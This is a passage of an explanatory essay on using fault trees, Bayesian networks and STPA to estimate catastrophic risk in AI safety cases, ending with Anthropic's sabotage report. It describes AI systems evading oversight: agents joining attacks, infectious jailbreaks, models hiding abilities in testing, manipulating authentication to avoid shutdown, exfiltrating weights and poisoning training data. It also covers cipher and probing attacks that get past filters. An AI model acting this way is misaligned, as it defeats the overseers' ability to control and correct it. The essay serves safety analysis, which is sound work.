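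Shared ignorance can make the estimate even less accurate. The 0.19 might be an average over two kinds of attack, one that the monitor catches 38% of the time and one that it never catches. If the system is equally likely to choose either kind and then uses only that kind, the formula gives about 2.6% for the visible kind and 100% for the invisible kind, given enough attempts. The average is about 51%, compared with the 5% that the formula gives for 0.19. Practice attempts won't correct this error unless the developer measures the chance of getting caught separately for each kind of attack.

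The formula also requires attempts to happen one at a time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack. When hundreds of agents act together, catching one may not stop the others in time. Clymer and colleagues describe one way agents could come to act together, an "infectious jailbreak", which is an input that makes a model ignore its safety training and pass the input on to other models. A developer could argue that its systems have different weaknesses, that it restricts their communication, or that it could quarantine affected systems before they caused a catastrophe. The danger is greatest if an affected system behaves normally for a while, because the jailbreak can spread before anybody notices it.

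### Do separately built programs fail separately?

Software engineers once hoped that if different people wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

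Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. The experiment used only one problem and student programmers, so the tenfold increase doesn't necessarily apply to other software. But it did show that people who never speak to each other can still produce correlated failures, because they are all working on the same problem.

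Language models have more in common than those students did. They are trained on overlapping data and often have similar designs, and some are modified copies of others. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents both broke a firm requirement of the same task. When the agents used the same model, they failed together on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Each agent must therefore have failed on between 36% and 40% of tasks, so when one failed, the other did too at least 90% of the time. The corresponding beta factor is roughly 0.95, far above the 0.1 in the invented example.

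Some of the agents worked in sequence, so a bad result from one could have caused the next to fail. But failures were also correlated when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation. It was weakest in one such arrangement, but even there the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed.

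Errors can also be correlated across larger groups of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If every model had been wrong half the time and the errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003%. A majority vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% that the best model achieved alone. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

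### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied much larger groups, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, this happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

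Some pairs of models were surprisingly alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design.

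The 60%, however, measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. An AND gate depends on how often both are wrong. Two filters that both let a dangerous answer through have failed together, even if for different reasons. Random choice is also a low standard of comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two capable models might both choose the most plausible wrong answer without sharing any particular flaw.

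Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and takes account of how confident each model is in each answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. More capable models have come out since both studies, so neither can show whether the trend has continued.

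Similarity is a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and attributed part of it to judges marking a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

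An output filter is often a language model too. If the developer built it from the hosted model, or trained it on similar data, the filter may miss the same answers that refusal training failed to prevent. These studies make independence a poor starting assumption, but they don't provide a value of β for the invented deployment, because none of them attacked a filter and a model together.

### Choosing safeguards that differ

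Developers can reduce correlated failures by using safeguards with different weaknesses, but safeguards with different names can still share weaknesses. Goel and colleagues mention "unlearning", a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that it functions in much the same way. A developer that counted unlearning as a separate barrier under the AND gate would probably be counting part of refusal training twice.

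Buying the filter from another company may help only a little. On the leaderboard where models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, coming from the same company was associated with a match rate only about two percentage points higher. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the "effective diversity" of a group of agents as an open research question. The developer needs to know how differently its safeguards behave under attack, and the number of models or suppliers is a poor measure of that.

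Diversity may also justify choosing a safeguard that is worse by itself. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attacks. One filter misses 5% of all attacks but 30% of those that beat refusal training, while another misses 10% in both cases. Then 3% of attacks get past both refusal training and the first filter, but only 1% get past both refusal training and the second. The developer should prefer the second filter, although it misses twice as many attacks when the filters are tested separately.

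A gain in accuracy can still outweigh a loss of diversity. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise recommends using better individual models or referring to legal sources instead of voting. But a wrong hire affects one employer, whereas in the invented deployment only a joint failure lets an attack through, so diversity should matter more there.

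Safeguards that use different mechanisms may be more likely to have different weaknesses. For example, an identity check doesn't depend on what customers write in their messages, so a disguised request can't defeat it, though a forged passport might. Pan and colleagues include independent verification among their controls for systems with several agents, and warn that it is invalid to multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model.

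### Testing safeguards together

A developer can also measure the joint failure directly, by testing the filter on answers from attacks that got past refusal training. Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal correlation, however many trials the developer runs. Switching off refusal training to generate dangerous answers would be quicker, but those answers might be plainly worded and so easier for the filter to catch than disguised ones. With an F1 of 0.1, the developer would need about 600 attacks to get 60 that reached the filter.

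Very few attacks would reach account review, so it makes more sense to test all three safeguards at once. The developer only has to show that the total is below the threshold, so it doesn't need the 3,000 clean trials that would support a joint probability of 0.001. If it can allot the whole 0.001 threshold to this top event, a joint probability of 0.009 is low enough, and about 330 attacks without a success would support that. This bound holds however correlated the safeguards' failures are.

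At three days each, 330 attacks would take one tester about four years, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Joint tests can reveal correlation between safeguards, but they can't make up for a weak red team.

### Giving the cause a name

If the developer can identify a shared cause, it should draw that cause as a basic event, as with the outage of the filtering service. Suppose it finds through testing that the shared 0.01 in the beta-factor calculation comes from attackers who write in a cipher. The hosted model answers in the cipher, which the filter and the reviewers can't read. The developer can put "the attacker uses a cipher that defeats all three safeguards" under an OR gate with the combination of separate failures. The total doesn't change, but the developer now knows what to fix. If making the filter decode such messages reduced the event's probability to 0.002,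 the total would fall from 0.0012 to about 0.0004.

Failures can also be dependent without a common cause, when one failure affects another. Andrews distinguishes these cases from common causes, such as the same bad maintenance on several identical sensors. One of his examples is queueing, in which several failed components wait for the same repair team. Account review could have a similar problem. If a new jailbreak makes refusal training fail for thousands of users, the filter may flag so many accounts that reviewers don't reach the dangerous one in time. The developer would need a higher probability for F3 on busy days, which an attacker might be able to cause deliberately.

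An analyst can model the shared causes the developer knows about as named events and use a beta factor for those that remain unidentified. The analyst should reduce β after naming a cause, or the calculation will count that cause twice.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a more general way to represent dependence. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. A table gives each node's probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. An analyst can convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network and then add arrows for dependencies the tree left out. Clymer and colleagues note that analysts have evaluated safety cases for some NASA spacecraft as Bayesian networks.

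In the invented deployment, a node for the attacker's skill could point to all three safeguards. If a tenth of competent attackers are experts, the tables might be:

| | Ordinary attacker (90%) | Expert (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Output filtering fails | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Account review fails | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The averages are the original F1, F2 and F3. The safeguards are independent for each type of attacker, so the analyst can multiply down each column:

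0.9 × (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.15) + 0.1 × (0.55 × 0.32 × 0.65) ≈ 0.0116

The total is then about 0.0013, again above the threshold. Almost 99% of the joint failures come from experts, so stopping ordinary attackers would hardly reduce the risk.

The network can also incorporate new evidence. If somebody gets past refusal training, the probability that this person is an expert rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that the filter will fail rises from 5% to 18.5%. The developer can check the 18.5% figure by testing the two safeguards together.

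Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. They object that many companies' thresholds rely only on tests of a model's abilities or on narrow scenarios. A network could combine those tests with evidence about attackers and defences, and analysts could update it as new evidence arrived. Their example is phishing, where the risk depends on factors such as how convincing and personal the messages are, how many an attacker can send and how good the countermeasures are.

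The main drawback of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities it needs. The independent calculation needs three for the safeguards, the beta-factor model needs four, and the network with two types of attacker needs seven. The developer has little evidence for the new ones, such as the share of attackers who are experts. The number of probabilities for a node doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so a node with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

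In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling it. A developer with no evidence about attackers' skill might do better with a beta factor, since it is easier to see how the result changes when only one number is in doubt. They also recommend comparing several models with different assumptions. In the invented example, the total is just above the threshold when calculated with the network or with the beta factor applied to the geometric mean, but just below it when the beta factor is applied to the smallest probability. Because these results disagree, the developer would learn more from joint tests than from a more elaborate network.

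## What if some events are unknown?

The calculations so far have assumed a complete tree with a known probability for every event. A developer may know that its reviewers could fail but not how often. It may also have left a cause out of the tree, or connected the events in a way that doesn't match how the deployment works. The developer can assign a worst-case probability to a known event and reserve some probability for causes it hasn't thought of. But if the tree as a whole is wrong, the developer can't detect the mistake from the tree's numbers and has to make a separate allowance for it.

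### A known event with an unknown probability

When an analyst has no evidence about an event, the cautious choice is to assume it will happen, which is called worst-case substitution. If the developer in the invented deployment knows nothing about its account reviewers, it sets F3 to 1, and the total is 0.0006, the same as without any reviewers. That still meets the threshold of 0.001, so the safety case can state that it doesn't rely on account review. Setting F2 to 1 instead gives 0.0021, which exceeds the threshold, so the developer can't release the model without some evidence about the output filter.

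It may not need much. With the other figures unchanged, the total is 0.0001 + 0.002 × F2, which stays within the threshold as long as F2 is no more than 0.45. Six realistic attacks without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence, whereas the original figure of 0.05 requires about 60. The analyst can work out a limit for each event in the same way:

| Event | Estimate | Largest value that keeps the total within 0.001 |
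|---|---|---|
| C: the model is capable | 0.5 | 1 |
| M: a competent malicious user tries | 0.2 | 1 |
| F1: refusal training fails | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| F2: output filtering fails | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| F3: account review fails | 0.2 | 1 |
| W: thieves steal and misuse the weights | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |

Each limit applies only if the other five estimates are right. The developer could know nothing about any one of C, M and F3 and still meet the threshold, but not if it knew nothing about two of them, because the total would then be at least 0.0012. The table also shows that the developer needs evidence about W. Its limit is very low, and worst-case substitution doesn't help because treating theft as certain would raise the total to 0.5.

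Setting F3 to 1 also spares the developer from having to know whether account review tends to fail together with the other safeguards, though the developer still has to account for any correlation between failures of refusal training and failures of the filter.

In a tree with only AND and OR gates, making a basic event more likely can never make the top event less likely, so the worst-case probability for an unknown event is 1. In other trees, an event can lower the risk. For example, if the model stops answering whenever the filtering service is down, an outage prevents attacks through the hosted service. An analyst who knows nothing about outages should then give them a probability of 0.

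The safety case for the Nimrod, the aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, might have looked very different under this rule, because the analysts had left the fatal hazard open. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A clean record of that length is weak evidence here, just as it was for biological attacks. If the analysts had treated every open hazard as certain until somebody closed it, they could not have concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe.

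### Causes missing from the tree

An analyst can't put a worst-case value on an event that is missing from the tree. Each cause under an OR gate raises the probability of the event above it or leaves it unchanged, so omitting a cause can make the result too low but never too high. Even if the developer has estimated every listed event correctly, the total is a lower bound on the risk.

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods for AI may give only a lower bound on risk, because analysts model a small selection of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help a developer identify the main routes to harm or compare safeguards. But a safety case has to show that the risk is below a threshold, which requires an upper bound. If the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 0.0002, the true probability of harm could still be 0.002.

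Omissions under an AND gate have the opposite effect. The invented tree leaves out the materials and laboratory that a malicious user might also need, and adding those conditions would lower the total. An incomplete tree can therefore overestimate the risk too, but a developer has no reason to expect the two kinds of omission to cancel out.

One remedy is to add an event called "other causes", which stands for every cause the analyst hasn't thought of. The developer puts a new OR gate directly below the top event, with the existing tree and "other causes" as its inputs. Putting "other causes" beneath C instead would assume that every unknown cause requires the ability the developer tested for. That may be false if, for example, somebody combines the model with a specialist tool and gets help that neither could give alone.

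If "other causes" has a probability of 0.001, the total becomes:

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0012

Even perfect safeguards and perfectly secure weights would only reduce this to 0.001, which is exactly the threshold. To meet the threshold with the existing safeguards, the developer has to argue that the probability of "other causes" is no more than about 0.0008.

It's hard to know what evidence would support such a figure. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 3,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe to support a limit of 0.001, and those deployments would have to resemble the new one. Records of past surprises are more useful. If a fifth of the serious failures in earlier deployments had causes missing from the trees, the developer might suppose that the listed causes make up four fifths of the risk. The unlisted causes would then add 0.00005. But less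 severe failures may be easier to predict than catastrophes, and new models bring new kinds of failure. An analyst who drew a tree in 2025 might well have left out hundreds of agents joining one attack, as happened in July 2026.

The developer could also estimate how many causes are missing by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 causes and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's causes, so its 15 causes may be about 60% of all the causes, which suggests a total of 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. It also doesn't show how probable the missing causes are, and one of them could matter more than all 23 that the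 teams found.

An event for "other causes" is worth including, even though some developers may be tempted to choose whatever probability lets the safety case pass. Readers can see the figure and dispute it. Leaving the event out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which would be hard to defend.

### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry faced the same problem after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, when the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group couldn't decide whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

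The study made mistakes in both directions. It had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, and the group wasn't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. But it had also used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check them.

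Lewis and colleagues thought that no fault tree or event tree could be complete, even in principle, and that an analyst should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omissions contribute little to the risk. They still called the method sound and recommended it even where analysts could only put bounds on some of the numbers. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anybody could use it to show with high confidence that a core meltdown was much less likely than the limit set by experience. A developer that has a threshold of 0.001 but doesn't have 3,000 years of experience is in a similar position.

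In its response, the NRC (1979) stopped treating the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs as long as they accounted for the criticisms. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. By that standard, the AI developer's finding that it relies more on the filter than on account review is easier to defend than its total of 0.0002.

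Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after its feedwater failed, a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The Reactor Safety Study had identified disturbances of normal operation, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect these findings. The study was therefore useful for deciding what to worry about, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

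Some analysts thought the direction of the error could be estimated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis report with earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. If these estimates were right, the study overstated the risk and greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures.

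### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has a more basic objection to fault trees. She argues that accidents arise from interactions between parts of a system as well as from the failure of parts. An analyst who looks only for failures may miss an accident in which every part works as intended.

The invented deployment could have such an accident. Suppose the filter tells users when it has blocked an answer, and staff review an account after three blocks. A malicious user could provoke two blocks, open another account and repeat the process, learning more each time about what the filter detects. The filter would block what it should and the reviewers would follow their rule, but the notices and the three-block threshold together would let the user keep learning without being reviewed.

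Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a team of people, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback about it, and an accident happens when this control doesn't keep the system within safe limits. The corresponding method of analysis is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

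1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazardous states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, the processes they control, and the instructions and feedback that pass between them.
3. Find the ways each instruction could be unsafe: nobody gives it when it's needed, somebody gives it when it isn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

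For account review, the developer would ask in the third step what happens if staff close an account too late or suspend it too briefly. In the fourth, it would ask what staff believe about the account and where that belief comes from. It might find that staff see blocks on one account at a time and can't tell that several accounts belong to the same person.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to people who control a system containing AI. It lists reasons why control might fail at each part of the control loop. The AI system might act faster than the controllers can respond. They might recognise the need to shut it down but depend on it too much to do so. They might relax a safety rule because there have been no accidents, when they have only been lucky. They might also underestimate the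 system's abilities because it hid them during testing. In another scenario, an AI system avoids an instruction by manipulating the authentication process so that the real controller appears to be an impostor.

Many of these problems would be hard to find by asking which component could break. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, also warn that control tends to decay as organisations become complacent. A company that fixes only the event that triggered an accident may leave the underlying weakness in place. An AI developer therefore has reason to check during the deployment window that reviewers still work as the safety case describes.

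The evidence for the method's use on AI is limited. Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. They found it easy to apply, but an imagined case can't show whether it would have prevented an accident. They studied one simple control loop during operation and left out interactions among several AI agents. They didn't compare the method with others, and they don't claim that it finds every hazard. They cite Simon Mylius's finding that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but a fault tree is a structured method, so this doesn't show that STPA is better than a fault tree.

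Defenders of fault trees can reply that the method never required anything to be broken. If a working relay closes at the wrong moment because something else sent it the wrong signal, the NRC's 1981 handbook counts that as a fault but not a failure. The "deficiencies" that Zeller added to his rover's fault trees serve a similar purpose. An analyst who notices that the attacker learns from blocked answers could add this to the tree as a cause of F2. If that raised F2 from 0.05 to 0.3, the total would be 0.0007.

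This reply shows that an analyst can draw an interaction in a fault tree, but not that the analyst would think of it. STPA, however, doesn't produce a probability to compare with a threshold. Lewis and colleagues thought the tree methods were the best available way to estimate probabilities when there was adequate data. A developer could therefore use STPA to look for causes and then add them to the tree. Feedback is harder to add, because a diagram without loops can't easily show an attacker and a team of reviewers who keep reacting to each other.

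### The multiple-stage fallacy

A tree can contain all the right events and still give a misleading overall probability because of the way people estimate long chains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a very low one. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, the overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

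The result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but his method has a weakness. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. People often forget this adjustment and are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 1. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

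An AI developer could make the same mistake with its safeguards. The hosted attack in the invented example already requires five events. An analyst might add the conditions that the attacker has patience, a convincing cover story and a second account, and give each a probability of 0.5, which would divide the attack's probability by eight. But somebody who has beaten all three safeguards almost certainly had whatever that required, so each extra condition should have a probability close to 1.

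Rejecting every argument that multiplies probabilities would also be a mistake. An attack that really requires five things is less likely than any one of them, and calling the calculation a fallacy doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The developer should estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, use figures close to 1 where they fit, and give other routes their own branches. The developer can also check the product against a direct measurement, such as a test of all the safeguards together. If dividing the same attack into more stages changes the product, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

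OR gates can lead to the opposite error. If an analyst lists 20 far-fetched causes and gives each a 1% chance because anything lower feels overconfident, the combined probability is about 18%.

### When the tree itself is wrong

Suppose the developer has drawn account review as a separate safeguard, but the reviewers see only the accounts that the output filter flags. If the filter misses an attack, nobody reviews the account, so F2 defeats both safeguards. Correcting the tree would raise the total to 0.0006. The developer can make that correction if it finds the mistake, but it also has to consider mistakes it hasn't found.

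Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the analysis is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

In the invented deployment, the tree gives P(X, given A) as 0.0002. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong, and that the risk is 2% if it is:

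P(X) = 0.0002 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0012

The total is now above the threshold, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Better safeguards would do little to lower the total unless they also reduced the 5% or the 2%. If tests lowered C to 0.001, the tree's own total would fall 500-fold, to 0.0000004, but the corrected total would fall only from 0.0012 to 0.001.

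A 5% chance of error is plausible. Ord and colleagues looked at errors in hospital drug doses, where people have a strong incentive to get the arithmetic right, and suggested that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate for risk analysis. At that rate, a safety case with 50 calculations would have about a 5% chance of containing a mistake. Many such mistakes would be harmless, but arithmetic is only one source of error. Ord and colleagues also cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted.

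They distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A safety case might similarly confuse a probability per message with a probability per attacker. A model error leaves out something that existing theory could have explained. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. A wrong gate in a fault tree is also a model error.

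An error of theory is a mistake in the background knowledge itself. Before anyone knew about radioactive heating, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. AI developers may be especially vulnerable to this kind of error because they don't have a settled theory of why a model behaves as it does. If it turned out that models can have dangerous abilities that no current test would bring out, the developer's figure for C would be wrong, and so would every calculation that used it.

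Cautious inputs don't solve the problem. Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates don't protect against a mistake in the theory, model or calculation. A developer that sets F3 to 1 still relies on the tree connecting the other events correctly.

The 2% risk given an error is harder to defend than the 5% chance of error. If none of the safeguards worked, the tree would give a risk of about 10% (C × M), so the 2% assumes that a wrong analysis would usually leave some protection in place. Other values are just as plausible. With a 5% chance of error, the developer meets the threshold only if the risk given an error is below about 1.6%. If that risk is 2%, the chance of error has to be below about 4%. The developer should show the total for a range of values, as it would for a beta factor.

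If the calculated risk is 50%, a mistake could as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate as higher, but if it is 0.0002, the true risk is more likely to be higher, because almost any other figure would be. Although every analysis might be wrong, Ord and colleagues argue that a safety case can still succeed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong.

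One example is a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The study made three arguments, each of which limits the danger if the one before it fails. The first was that any such black hole would decay almost at once. The second was that a stable one would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have made similar objects, which the Earth had survived. The third was that either a black hole would grow too slowly to matter or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

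An AI developer could add a fallback argument in the same way. It might study what an attacker would still need after getting the model's help, without using the fault tree. Suppose that if the tree is wrong, there is a 90% chance that this second argument holds and limits the risk to 0.002, and a 10% chance that the risk is 0.02. The total is then:

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0004

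This is well below the threshold, although the developer hasn't changed any safeguards. The improvement depends on the two arguments having different weaknesses. If both use the same red team's results, the 90% is probably too high.

### How confident does the developer need to be?

A developer that can't say how bad things would be if its analysis were wrong can assume the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, work out what follows. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that a system's failure probability is at most *y*. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability that the system fails is therefore no more than:

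(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If the AI developer is 95% confident that its risk is at most 0.0002, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0002 − 0.00001, or about 5%. This is much higher than the 0.0012 from Ord and colleagues' formula because the bound treats catastrophe as certain if the analysis is wrong. To lower the bound to 0.001, the developer would need to be about 99.92% confident that its risk is at most 0.0002, and it's hard to imagine what evidence about an AI model would justify that much confidence.

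Bishop and colleagues wrote the paper partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000, after a review found that the plant would still be safe enough. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident in the stricter figure could treat the weaker one as certain. Under the paper's formula, this would require 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. Later testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

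The bound is less severe for a single safeguard. If 60 trials without a failure make the developer 95% confident that F2 is at most 0.05, the formula gives 0.0975. Using that value in the tree raises the total from 0.0002 to about 0.0003, assuming the other figures are right and the safeguards fail independently.

Experience without failures also helps. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is initially 99% confident that a failure probability is at most 0.0005. The bound starts at about 0.0105, but after 50 demands without a failure it is less than 0.0006. However long the record, the bound can't fall below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives a judgement about lower values. The demands must represent real use, and somebody must notice every failure. Developers could build up such a record for a filter through staged attacks, but they can't for the top event, because a whole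 year of deployment counts as only one demand.

Doubt about the analysis therefore matters most early in a deployment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that an accident will happen less than once in a billion uses. If there is a 1% chance that the claim is wrong, and the probability of an accident could then be as high as one in 1,000 per use, the upper bound on the overall probability is about one in 100,000 per use. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and a stricter claim would hardly lower it. The paper mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong an approved safety assessment can be. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do when expensive analyses "are so often wrong". The 2024 paper suggests studying how often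 and how badly past safety claims have failed, so that analysts have some evidence for the numbers in these formulas.

As another precaution, the AI developer could first release a new system to a tenth of its intended users. If that reduced the risk from a wrong analysis in proportion, from 2% to 0.2%, the total would be at most about 0.0003 instead of 0.0012. The risk might not fall that much, because a thief can steal the weights however few customers there are, and a determined attacker might be among the first to sign up. A small release would at least give the developer time to find mistakes in its tree before releasing the model to everyone.

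## Would trees improve the safety cases that AI developers have published?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a detailed argument that one of their models is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. Neither company used a fault tree, but both arguments contain enough detail for someone else to draw one. Outside reviewers have examined both arguments, so we can compare the flaws they found with those a tree would have exposed. OpenAI turned to safety cases later, after its own agents attacked another company.

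### Anthropic's nine pathways

Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report. Anthropic defines sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so the report doesn't cover misuse by people. The top claim is that this risk is very low but not negligible. Anthropic gives no probability because it thinks its staff understand the possible routes to catastrophe too poorly to agree on a number. Readers therefore can't tell whether "very low" means below a threshold such as 0.1%.

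Anthropic originally hoped to argue separately that the model couldn't carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that staff would catch it if it did. Bowman (2025) explains why the company gave up this plan in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them. Tests can't rule out that an unusual conversation could make a well-behaved model misbehave. No leading developer yet has all the monitoring it would need for a convincing control argument.

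The three arguments wouldn't have been independent either. Anthropic trusts fairly simple monitoring partly on the grounds that the model isn't skilled enough to evade it, so a more capable model would weaken two of the three arguments at once.

The published report instead makes three general claims about the model. It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then applies these claims, along with dozens of smaller ones, to nine pathways. The model might:

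- do poor work on safety research, a little at a time
- sabotage a few important safety experiments
- plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- poison the training data of later models
- leak the company's confidential information
- copy its weights to an outside server and run there
- run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company
- sabotage research at another AI developer
- manipulate decisions in a major government

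For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. It then rates each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong. The evidence includes tests of the model's abilities, an audit of its behaviour, monitoring data and experience with earlier models.

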